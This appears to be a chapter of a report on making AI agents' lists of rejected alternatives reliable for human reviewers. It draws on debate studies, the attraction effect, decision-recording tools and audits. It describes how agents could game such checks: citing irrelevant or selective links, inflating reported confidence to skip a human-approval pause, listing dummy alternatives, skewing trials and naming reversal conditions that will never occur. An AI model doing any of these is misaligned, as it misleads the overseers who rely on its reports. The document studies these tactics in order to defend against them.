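An agent that rejects an outage as an explanation also writes the case against it, so no one argues for the outage. Researchers have studied a remedy called debate, in which two AI models defend opposing answers and a judge chooses between them. They often compare debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer, which may be wrong.

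*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan et al., 2024) tested debate on questions about stories that only the debaters could read. Debate raised human judges' accuracy from 60% without help to 88%, and model judges' accuracy from 48% to 76%. The debaters could quote from the story, and the software marked which quotations were genuine. Kenton et al. (2024) tested more kinds of task, with models as judges. When the debaters had no private information, judges were not consistently more accurate after a debate than when they answered directly.

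Someone reading an agent's report is usually closer to the position of Khan's judges, because the agent has read logs that the reader hasn't. The marked quotations may also have mattered a lot, and an ordinary list of alternatives has nothing like them.

Judges' existing beliefs affect how much debate helps them. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged claims about COVID-19 more accurately after a debate than after hearing a single advocate, but those who already held mainstream scientific views benefited most. Sceptical judges changed their answers in similar ways under both methods, though debate reduced their overconfidence.

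The newest results are in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026). People chose between two statements on an unfamiliar scientific subject, such as mirror life, then read arguments by Claude Opus 4.5 and chose again. The debaters wrote at the same time because earlier work had found that judges may favour the second speaker.

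| What the human judges received | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| Two advocates | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| One advocate | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Two advocates, with judges' votes combined by weight | 45.8% | 65.3% |

The improvements with two advocates were statistically significant but modest, since tossing a coin would be right 50% of the time. Judging from the percentages, the first two groups seem to have had only about 92 and 80 people, so the difference between their final scores could be due to chance. Carro and colleagues also say that the benefit carried over to related questions, but the rise there, from 50.6% to 58.4%, was not statistically significant.

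Having one agent write both cases may not be equivalent. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) found that models argue more persuasively for positions they agree with. If the shop's agent blames the release and then has to argue that an outage was the cause, its case for the outage may be weaker than the evidence warrants.

### How an inferior option can change the choice

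A list of alternatives can mislead even if every entry is accurate. Huber, Payne and Puto (1982), in *Adding Asymmetrically Dominated Alternatives*, had people choose between two products, each better than the other in one respect. They then added a third that was worse in every respect than one of the two, but not the other. Few people chose the third product, but a larger share chose the one that was better than it in every respect. This result, called the attraction effect, conflicts with a standard assumption that adding an option can't increase the share of people who choose an existing one.

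Suppose 100 managers have to choose a payment provider, first from two options and then from three. The shares are invented:

| Provider | Fee | Hours offline last year | Chosen from two | Chosen from three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 1.4% | 6 | 50 | 40 |
| South | 1.9% | 2 | 50 | 60 |
| East | 2.0% | 3 | Not offered | 0 |

East costs more than South and is less reliable, so nobody should choose it. It makes South look good, but it doesn't show whether South is better than North. Managers can work that out from the fees and the time offline. For a shop with sales of $1 million a year, North saves $5,000 in fees compared with South. Its four extra hours offline would cost about $460 in sales, if they fell at average times. North is clearly better for this shop, and adding East led ten more managers to the wrong choice.

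East is harmful in a different way from a dummy alternative such as building a payment network, because it is a real provider that an agent might include in good faith. To reduce the risk, an agent can leave out or separately list any option that is worse than another in every respect, and calculate how the remaining ones compare.

Later studies replicated the attraction effect only under some conditions. Frederick, Lee and Baskin (2014), in *The Limits of Attraction*, found it when numbers described the options but generally not when people saw pictures or experienced the products. Yang and Lynn (2014) found it reliably in 11 of 91 attempts. Trendl, Stewart and Mullett (2021) found no effect when people chose between films. Huber, Payne and Puto responded to the 2014 criticisms by arguing that the effect requires people to see easily that one option beats another and not to have strong preferences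 already.

An agent's comparison table often meets those conditions, because it describes options in numbers and makes an inferior one obvious. But the agent also recommends an option, and the experiments included no recommendation. A recommendation may influence the manager much more than an inferior entry does.

### The dissent over Iraq's aluminium tubes

In October 2002 the US intelligence agencies issued a joint estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes. Iraq had tried to buy large numbers of high-strength aluminium tubes, and most agencies judged that they were for centrifuges, which can enrich uranium for nuclear weapons. The Department of Energy and the State Department's intelligence bureau thought the tubes were more likely for conventional rockets. The estimate included their dissent, but the majority view prevailed.

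The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence concluded in its 2004 report on prewar intelligence that the information available at the time pointed to rockets. It also found that the estimate was wrong to claim that the tubes' material and precision far exceeded what any non-nuclear use required. The correct hypothesis was therefore on the list, but it was rejected partly because of this false claim.

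Few readers of the estimate knew enough about rockets to check that reason. But they could see that the dissenters included the Department of Energy, which had much of the government's expertise on centrifuges. The public version mentioned that some specialists thought the tubes were for conventional weapons but did not name the dissenting agencies, and the committee criticised it for this.

Accepting the dissent might not have changed a reader's overall view, because the Department of Energy still agreed, on other evidence, that Iraq was restarting its nuclear programme. The presidential commission that reported on the same failures in 2005 also faulted analysts for not seriously considering the alternative that Iraq had given up its banned weapons.

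The case shows that knowing who raised an objection can help a reader who can't judge the objection itself. Readers don't get that clue when an agent writes every entry in its own voice. The case is memorable because the dissenters were right, so it can't show how often readers wrongly ignore a printed alternative.

### Experts, hurried readers and model reviewers

Most of the people in these experiments were students or online workers with no special knowledge of the task, so the evidence on experts is limited. Mechanics noticed missing branches somewhat better than students did, but not well. In Benk and Miller's experiment, people who knew more about the task were better at recognising themes, but recommendations lowered their criterion as much as they lowered other participants'. They were still lay participants, so the result may not apply to an engineer with ten years' experience of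 payment systems.

A recommendation may help experts in a hurry more than neutral evidence does. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025) tested medical experts on time-critical cases. They made better decisions when an AI summarised the information and recommended an action than when they had no AI. A summary alone had no significant effect on the accuracy of their diagnoses. Recommendations that conflicted with an expert's first idea often prompted the expert to reconsider, which a neutral summary may not do.

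This contradicts Miller less than it seems to, because he excludes decisions that leave no time to explore, and the study tried only one kind of summary. An engineer with five minutes to restore payments is in a similar position to those medical experts. The agent might do best to give that engineer a recommendation and the one fact most likely to overturn it.

Some developers will have another model read the list. In Carro and colleagues' experiments, debate helped some model judges and not others. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that could be chance. Using groups of model judges did not significantly improve accuracy. In groups of similar judges, a minority that started with the right answer abandoned it more often than a minority that started with the wrong answer corrected it, even when the minority with the right answer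 was more confident. Several copies of one model may therefore drop a valid objection after discussing it.

None of these studies gave readers an agent's finished report, with its recommendation and its list of rejected alternatives, and then measured how often they found a planted fault. A company could run this test on its own past incidents by removing the true cause from some lists, giving a bad reason for rejecting it in others, and counting how many engineers ask about that cause before they approve the fix.

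## Ways to tie the list to the work the agent did

Readers often miss a bad reason or a missing cause, so making them read more carefully has limited effect. A developer can also change what the agent has to submit. On the third view of the list, the requirement is worth having if a false list is harder to produce than a true one, because fewer unsound recommendations will then come with a credible-looking list.

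Requiring the shop's agent to cite the log of the last switch test, for example, exposes an invented figure. It also encourages an agent that hasn't read the log to do the work that the list was supposed to show, because opening the log is usually easier than making up a convincing reference.

### Recording the options before the choice

If an agent lists its hypotheses after settling on one, nobody can tell whether it seriously considered the others. A developer can have the agent record each hypothesis, and what it would expect to see if that hypothesis were true, before it opens the evidence. At the shop, the agent would write that a faulty release should cause failures only after 14:10. Software, not the agent, should timestamp the record and save a copy of everything the agent had read by then.

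Scientists similarly use preregistration, committing to their hypotheses and analysis before collecting data. In *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, Vaccaro (2026) argues that researchers who run experiments on agents should do the same. Preregistration's protection depends on the data not existing yet, as Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026) point out in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*. A researcher who uses a language model to label data can try prompts until the labels support the desired conclusion, then preregister the prompt that worked. Thomas et al. propose that researchers commit to repeating the analysis on the first suitable model released after they preregister.

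They tested this on two questions with no real effect to find: how many peer reviews from 2020 were written by AI, and whether people ate less on the second of two ordinary days. Across 20 models and 11 combinations of prompts and settings, a false effect found with one model failed to appear with the next in 73.9% of cases for the reviews and 72.7% for the diets.

Chance may explain much of the figure for diets. The researchers counted an effect if a model picked the second day in at least 53 of 100 cases, which a model guessing at random would do about 31% of the time. About 69% of effects produced by random guessing would therefore disappear on the next model. Discarding these chance results is still useful, but most of the benefit may come from having to try again on something new.

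An agent should record its hypotheses before it opens the logs, not just before it writes the report. An early record proves that an option was on the list by a certain time, and the trace shows whether the agent had already seen the decisive evidence. But the agent could still record two dummy alternatives at the start and ignore them, so the record doesn't prove that it took them seriously. The best evidence that early recording improves the comparison is Tetlock's experiment on people who expected to justify their views, and nobody appears to have repeated it with agents.

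### How one agent tool stores alternatives

CleverAgents, a tool for planning and carrying out software tasks, saves a record whenever an agent reports a decision. According to *Decision Recording Protocol* (Freeman, 2026), the agent calls a function and supplies the question, the chosen option and a rationale. The alternatives and a confidence score are optional. The software then saves the agent's context and a checkpoint from which the agent can restart. It also stores a hash of the context, a short code that would no longer match if somebody altered the saved copy.

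CleverThis' *Decision Recording and Tree API (v3.2.0)* gives this example, in which an agent chooses how programs should exchange data:

| Part of the record | What the agent stores |
|---|---|
| The question it faced | What approach to take |
| Its choice | A REST interface |
| The options it rejected | GraphQL and gRPC |
| How confident it was, from 0 to 1 | 0.85 |
| Its rationale | REST is simpler, and existing tools support it better |

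One rationale has to cover both alternatives, so a reader can't tell whether GraphQL was rejected because it was complicated or because the team's tools didn't support it. Operad's *Decisions* describes another tool, which stores a separate reason for each rejected alternative. In its example, an agent approves an insurance claim. It decides against denying the claim because the policy covers the damage, and against passing it to a human because the evidence is strong and the amount is within limits.

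CleverAgents also records the choice late. In Freeman's outline, the agent compares the options and picks the best before it calls the function to report its choice. The saved context therefore shows what the agent knew when it reported the choice, but not whether it weighed the alternatives beforehand. Freeman acknowledges that models may not call the function consistently, and proposes checking afterwards for missing types of decision. The software pauses for a person's approval if the agent's reported confidence is too low, but an agent can avoid the pause by reporting a higher number.

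*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends keeping the inputs, the selected action, the rejected alternatives and the model version that made the choice, so that someone can re-evaluate the decision later. It warns that recording every fragment of output instead produces thousands of events with no clear decision point.

### Linking each rejection to evidence

A link from a rejection reason to a log line or a test result proves that the record exists, and saves the reader from searching for it. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, measured how much such records help a reviewer. They studied two systems that carry out whole research projects, from the first idea to the finished paper, and looked for four flaws:

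- choosing unsuitable benchmarks, such as ones that are too easy
- letting test data leak into training
- using misleading measures of success
- reporting only the results that happened to look good

For each flaw, the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash reviewed 200 projects, half of which had the flaw. It reviewed them both with and without the logs and code.

| Measure | Paper alone | Paper, logs and code |
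|---|---|---|
| Correct verdicts | 51.4% | 74.0% |
| Flawed projects caught | 47.0% | 78.3% |
| Sound projects wrongly flagged | 44.3% | 30.0% |
| F1 score (1 is perfect) | 0.48 | 0.75 |
| Selective reporting caught | 32% | 67% |
| Projects wrongly flagged for selective reporting | 25% | 27% |

The F1 score combines the share of flaws the reviewer caught with the share of its warnings that were right. With only the paper, the reviewer did about as well as chance. Selective reporting is the flaw most like hiding a rejected option. Giving the reviewer logs and code roughly doubled the share of these cases it caught and hardly changed the false alarms.

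Many of the warnings would still be wrong in practice, because probably fewer than half of the projects would be flawed. If one project in ten were flawed, about 22% of the projects flagged with logs and code would be flawed, compared with 11% of those flagged from the paper alone. A warning would then be a reason to look more closely but not to reject the work.

The study gives clearer evidence for keeping records than for linking to them. The reviewer was a model rather than a person, and it received whole logs with no pointers to the relevant lines. The researchers also planted some flaws by hand, and when they planted a data leak, they edited the logs to match, so the logs were certain to contain the evidence. They acknowledge that their method may miss a flaw that never appears in the logs.

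Suh, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Atlas*, asked 14 researchers to review agent runs that had lasted 84 minutes on average. Each researcher reviewed one run in an ordinary chat window and another in Atlas, which draws the run as a tree. The branches include the directions the agent ruled out or put off, with its reasons. The chat log contained the same information, but participants often couldn't find it. Their median rating for how well they understood the agent's decisions was 6.0 with Atlas and 3.8 without. The ratings are self-reported, and the study didn't count how many of the agent's mistakes participants found.

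Links can also mislead. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses*, Ding and colleagues (2025) showed people chatbot answers with zero, one or five citations. People trusted the answers with citations more, even when the citations were random. An agent could therefore make a bad list more convincing by linking every entry to something irrelevant.

Software can catch an invented link by checking that the record exists and contains the quoted line. A person or a second model still has to judge whether the line supports the reason. The link should lead to the original tool output, because the agent's own summary could repeat a mistake in the reason it gave.

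An agent can cite accurate links selectively and still leave out the one fact that matters. In the original payment report, it could have linked correctly to the provider's status page and the visitor numbers but omitted the 14:02 line. Software can make this harder by comparing the links with the trace and listing everything the agent opened but didn't cite. That list would have included the payment log.

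### Trying the runner-up

Sometimes an agent must choose between two options that look equally sensible on the available evidence. *SWE-Trail* (2026) describes a way to find such choices in the work of coding agents. It compares a successful and a failed attempt at the same problem, finds where they diverged, and checks, with the outcomes hidden, whether both next steps were defensible given what the agent knew. If they were, a better-written reason for rejecting one would probably not have helped, but a short trial of both might have.

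The agent at the shop could undo the release on one of its ten servers for ten minutes. If the release caused the failures, payments on that server should recover. The result would be stronger evidence than an argument, because the agent can't make the payments succeed by describing the release differently. However, if the release contained a security fix, that server would be without it during the trial.

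An agent can skew a trial by choosing a weak runner-up, giving it little effort or stopping early. It can also run many trials and report the most flattering. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah found a tendency of this kind in the systems they studied. Each system had to pick the best of five versions of a project, and the researchers reversed the versions' test scores. Test scores are supposed to be kept for a final check, so they shouldn't affect the choice. The AI Scientist v2 had never picked the version with the worst training and validation results, but it did so 49% of the time once that version had the best test score. For Agent Laboratory, the share rose from 1% to 10%.

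A developer can limit this by having the agent choose the runner-up, the measure and the length of the trial in advance, and report every trial it runs. Many options can't be tried quickly. For example, the shop can't switch provider for ten minutes if a switch takes three hours.

### Reversal conditions that someone can check

*Architecture Decision Record* suggests noting any changes that should make a team re-evaluate its decision. Such a condition commits the agent to a prediction that later events can contradict. The condition needs to specify where and when to look, such as "check at 16:00 whether payments have recovered". Ideally, software would run the check, because engineers tend to forget about a decision once the trouble is over.

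The easiest way for an agent to game this is to name a condition that will almost certainly never come true. Asking for a probability helps expose this over time. Suppose an agent gives each of 100 unrelated conditions a 10% chance of coming true within a year, and none does. If the probabilities were right, this would happen less than once in 30,000 times, so the agent has been choosing conditions that are less likely to come true than it claims.

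No study in this literature has measured whether reversal conditions make agents' rejections more reliable. The case for them rests on Heuer's argument that people find it harder to explain away an event they named in advance. A reversal condition also doesn't prove that the agent's stated reason was its real one.

### A separate agent for the best rejected option

Organisations have long appointed devil's advocates to argue against the favoured plan. *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) compared sincere dissenters with three kinds of devil's advocate: one whose known opinion matched the assigned role, one whose known opinion conflicted with it, and one whose opinion nobody knew. People produced more and better solutions when they faced a sincere dissenter than when they faced any of the three. In an earlier comparison, a devil's advocate had seemed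 to make people think mainly of further support for their original view.

In *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, a Behavioral Scientist interview about her work, Nemeth gives one explanation, which is that people can't argue with someone who is pretending. She also says that even a dissenter who is wrong can free others to think for themselves.

The experiment involved people, and it's unclear whether a language model can dissent sincerely. A developer can get closer to sincere dissent by starting five fresh agents on the same evidence and having each reach its own diagnosis. If two of them blame the release, one of those two should write the case for that diagnosis. If all five agree, the developer can only assign an agent to argue for an alternative. Their agreement is weak reassurance, because copies of one model may share blind spots.

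The advocate should pick which rejected option to defend, since the original agent could otherwise give it one that was never seriously considered. A model that has to object will nearly always produce an objection, so the reader learns little from the fact that it objected. It is more useful to ask the advocate for a fact in the trace that the report omits or a check that the agent never made. The debate experiments modestly support hearing from a second advocate, but none of them tested this narrower task.

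### What government auditors ask for

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, combines several of these devices in its guidance on the analysis of alternatives (AOA), a formal comparison of ways to meet a need. GAO's *Phase: Initialize the AOA process* requires the team to write down its selection criteria and methods before comparing alternatives. GAO's *Appendix XI* states that the alternatives should be sufficient, diverse and viable.

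GAO's *Phase: Document and review the AOA process* then asks the team to put everything in one document, including why it rated each alternative viable or not, the assumptions behind each alternative, and an analysis of how much the result depends on those assumptions. The team must not begin with a solution in mind. Afterwards, a reviewer from outside the programme's chain of command checks whether the team followed the guidance. GAO also recommends earlier reviews for some projects, for example after the team decides which alternatives are viable, because fixing a bias then is easier than redoing the study. A team that doesn't follow a reviewer's recommendation must record why.

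For agents, independence would mean that the developer, not the agent that did the work, chooses the reviewer, writes its instructions and gives it the full trace. An early review would especially help the shop's manager who asks which provider to switch to, because a reviewer could point out at the start that the question leaves out the option of staying with the current one.

Requiring an analysis doesn't make it a good one. In the Defense Department, an analysis of alternatives is a key first step in buying a weapon system, yet GAO's *Defense Acquisitions* (2009) found that many of these analyses had not robustly assessed the options. GAO's guidance is advice from experienced auditors, who give reasons for it but no trial comparing projects that followed it with projects that didn't.

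### Auditing a random sample

None of these methods directly shows whether a stated reason influenced the agent's choice. The defect-removal test comes closest. It deletes the stated defect and checks whether the agent then changes its choice. Running it on every entry would take too many resources, but a developer can run it on a random sample of entries, chosen after the agent has submitted its lists.

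Suppose the developer tests 30 entries from 1,000 reports and finds 6 reasons that made no difference. Even if the test never erred, the true share among all the entries could plausibly be from about 10% to 37%. Testing 200 entries and finding 40 such reasons would narrow this to between 15% and 26%. If each entry takes 30 runs of the original task, 30 with the relevant edit and 30 with an irrelevant edit, testing 30 entries takes 2,700 runs. At a hypothetical price of 50 cents a run, that would cost $1,350, or $1.35 per report.

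Such prices are realistic only if the agent can restart from a point shortly before its decision. The checkpoints in CleverAgents nearly allow this, but the tool saves them when the agent reports its choice, so a restarted run would already contain the comparison the auditor wants to test. The auditor needs a checkpoint from before the agent compared the options.

An audit measures how far to trust an agent in general, but it can't show whether a particular report is trustworthy. If a developer trains the agent to pass the audit, the agent may also learn to cite obvious defects whose removal would change any sensible agent's choice, whether or not those defects decided the original one. Developers should therefore keep audit results out of training. Rastogi's results were mixed, so the test is still unproven on simple questions, and nobody appears to have published an audit of agents' deliverables.

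### The payment report, rewritten

Here is what the shop's agent might hand over at 15:00 if it used these devices:

> **Diagnosis:** An outage at the payment provider probably caused the failures, which began at 14:02.
>
> **Recommendation:** Keep the 14:10 release, phone the provider, and ask customers to try again later.
>
> **Recorded at 14:34, before the agent opened any logs:** If the release caused the failures, they start after 14:10. If a traffic surge caused them, visitor numbers rise first. If the provider caused them, they can start at any time.

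| Rejected | Reason | Where to check | Reopen if |
|---|---|---|---|
| The release caused the failures | The first failure came at 14:02, eight minutes before the release | Payment log, line 4118; release record | Payments still fail 15 minutes after the provider reports normal service |
| A traffic surge caused the failures | Visitor numbers were within 3% of a normal afternoon | Visitor count, 13:30 to 14:30 | A corrected count shows a rise before 14:02 |
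| Undo the release on all servers | Undoing it on one server changed nothing: 22% of payments failed there and on the others | Trial results, 14:41 to 14:51 | Payments still fail 15 minutes after the provider reports normal service |
| Switch to another provider | A switch takes three hours, and past outages ended within one | Log of the last switch test; list of past outages | The provider expects the outage to last more than another three hours |

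> **Evidence against the diagnosis:** The provider's status page lists no incident.
>
> **Best objection from a second agent:** The payment log's clock may be slow. The agent compared it with the release system's clock, and the two clocks agreed to within a second.
>
> **Opened but not cited:** Customer complaints, server load.

The line from 14:02 is now next to the hypothesis it contradicts. That line is hard to leave out because the agent had already written, in the record from 14:34, that a faulty release would cause failures only after 14:10. A reader who sees that prediction will look for when the failures started. If the agent had opened the payment log and ignored it, the last line of the report would list the log.

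The report's case for an outage still rests mostly on ruling out the other causes, and a cause that nobody listed might fit every row. None of these methods removes that weakness, which is a good reason for the recommendation to include a phone call to the provider.

### What the list is worth

The value of a list, before costs, is the chance that the recommendation is bad, times the chance that the list reveals this in time, times the loss it prevents. Suppose 10% of an agent's recommendations are bad, each bad one costs $5,000, and an engineer spends $30 worth of time reading each list. If the lists reveal 30% of the bad recommendations, each list is worth an average of 0.1 × 0.3 × $5,000, or $150. If they reveal only 2%, each is worth $10, which is less than the $30 spent reading it.

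A decorative list wastes the engineer's time and can also lead them to miss errors. Suppose the engineer would normally catch 20% of bad recommendations by checking independently, but catches only 12% when a list makes the agent look thorough. Missing the extra 8% costs 0.1 × 0.08 × $5,000, or $40 per report.

| Per report | List reveals 30% | List reveals 2% | List reveals 2%, and the reader checks less |
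|---|---|---|---|
| Losses prevented by the list | $150 | $10 | $10 |
| Extra losses from misplaced trust | $0 | $0 | −$40 |
| Reading time | −$30 | −$30 | −$30 |
| **Net value** | **$120** | **−$20** | **−$60** |

The size of the drop from 20% to 12% is invented. The experiment by Ding and colleagues makes some drop plausible, because even random citations raised trust in a chatbot's answers, but it did not measure the consequences of bad decisions.

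With these figures, and ignoring misplaced trust, a list is worth the cost of reading it if it reveals more than 6% of bad recommendations. If a trial, a second agent and a share of the audits add $20 per report, the list has to reveal more than 10%. Both thresholds also assume that the list never leads a reader to reject a good recommendation. Rejecting 5% of the good ones, at $200 each, would cost another $9 per report.

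The requirement therefore suits decisions where a mistake is expensive and hard to undo, no quick test can settle the matter, and the reader has the access and knowledge to check the entries. A change of payment provider meets all these conditions. If a mistake would cost only $200, a list that reveals 30% of errors is worth $6, less than the $30 it costs to read. The quality of the agent matters too. If only 2% of its recommendations are bad, the same list is worth $30, which just covers the cost of reading it. As agents improve, developers should expect to require lists for fewer decisions, unless the stakes also rise.

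The same reasoning determines how long the list should be. Suppose each entry takes $10 worth of time to read. If the most serious rival lets readers catch 20% of bad recommendations, the next another 7%, and the third another 3%, those entries are worth $100, $35 and $15. A fourth that catches another 1% is worth $5, less than the time it takes to read, so the agent should put it in a linked file instead of the report. Each run in the Atlas study had about 28 ruled-out or postponed options, and few readers would gain much from seeing all of them at once.

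A longer list makes sense if a mistake would cost much more. If it would cost $500,000, the fourth entry is worth $500. A longer list also helps readers who want ideas instead of a verdict. Eight of the 14 researchers who tried Atlas treated the abandoned directions as possible next steps, and one immediately decided that the next experiment would follow a direction the agent had declined.
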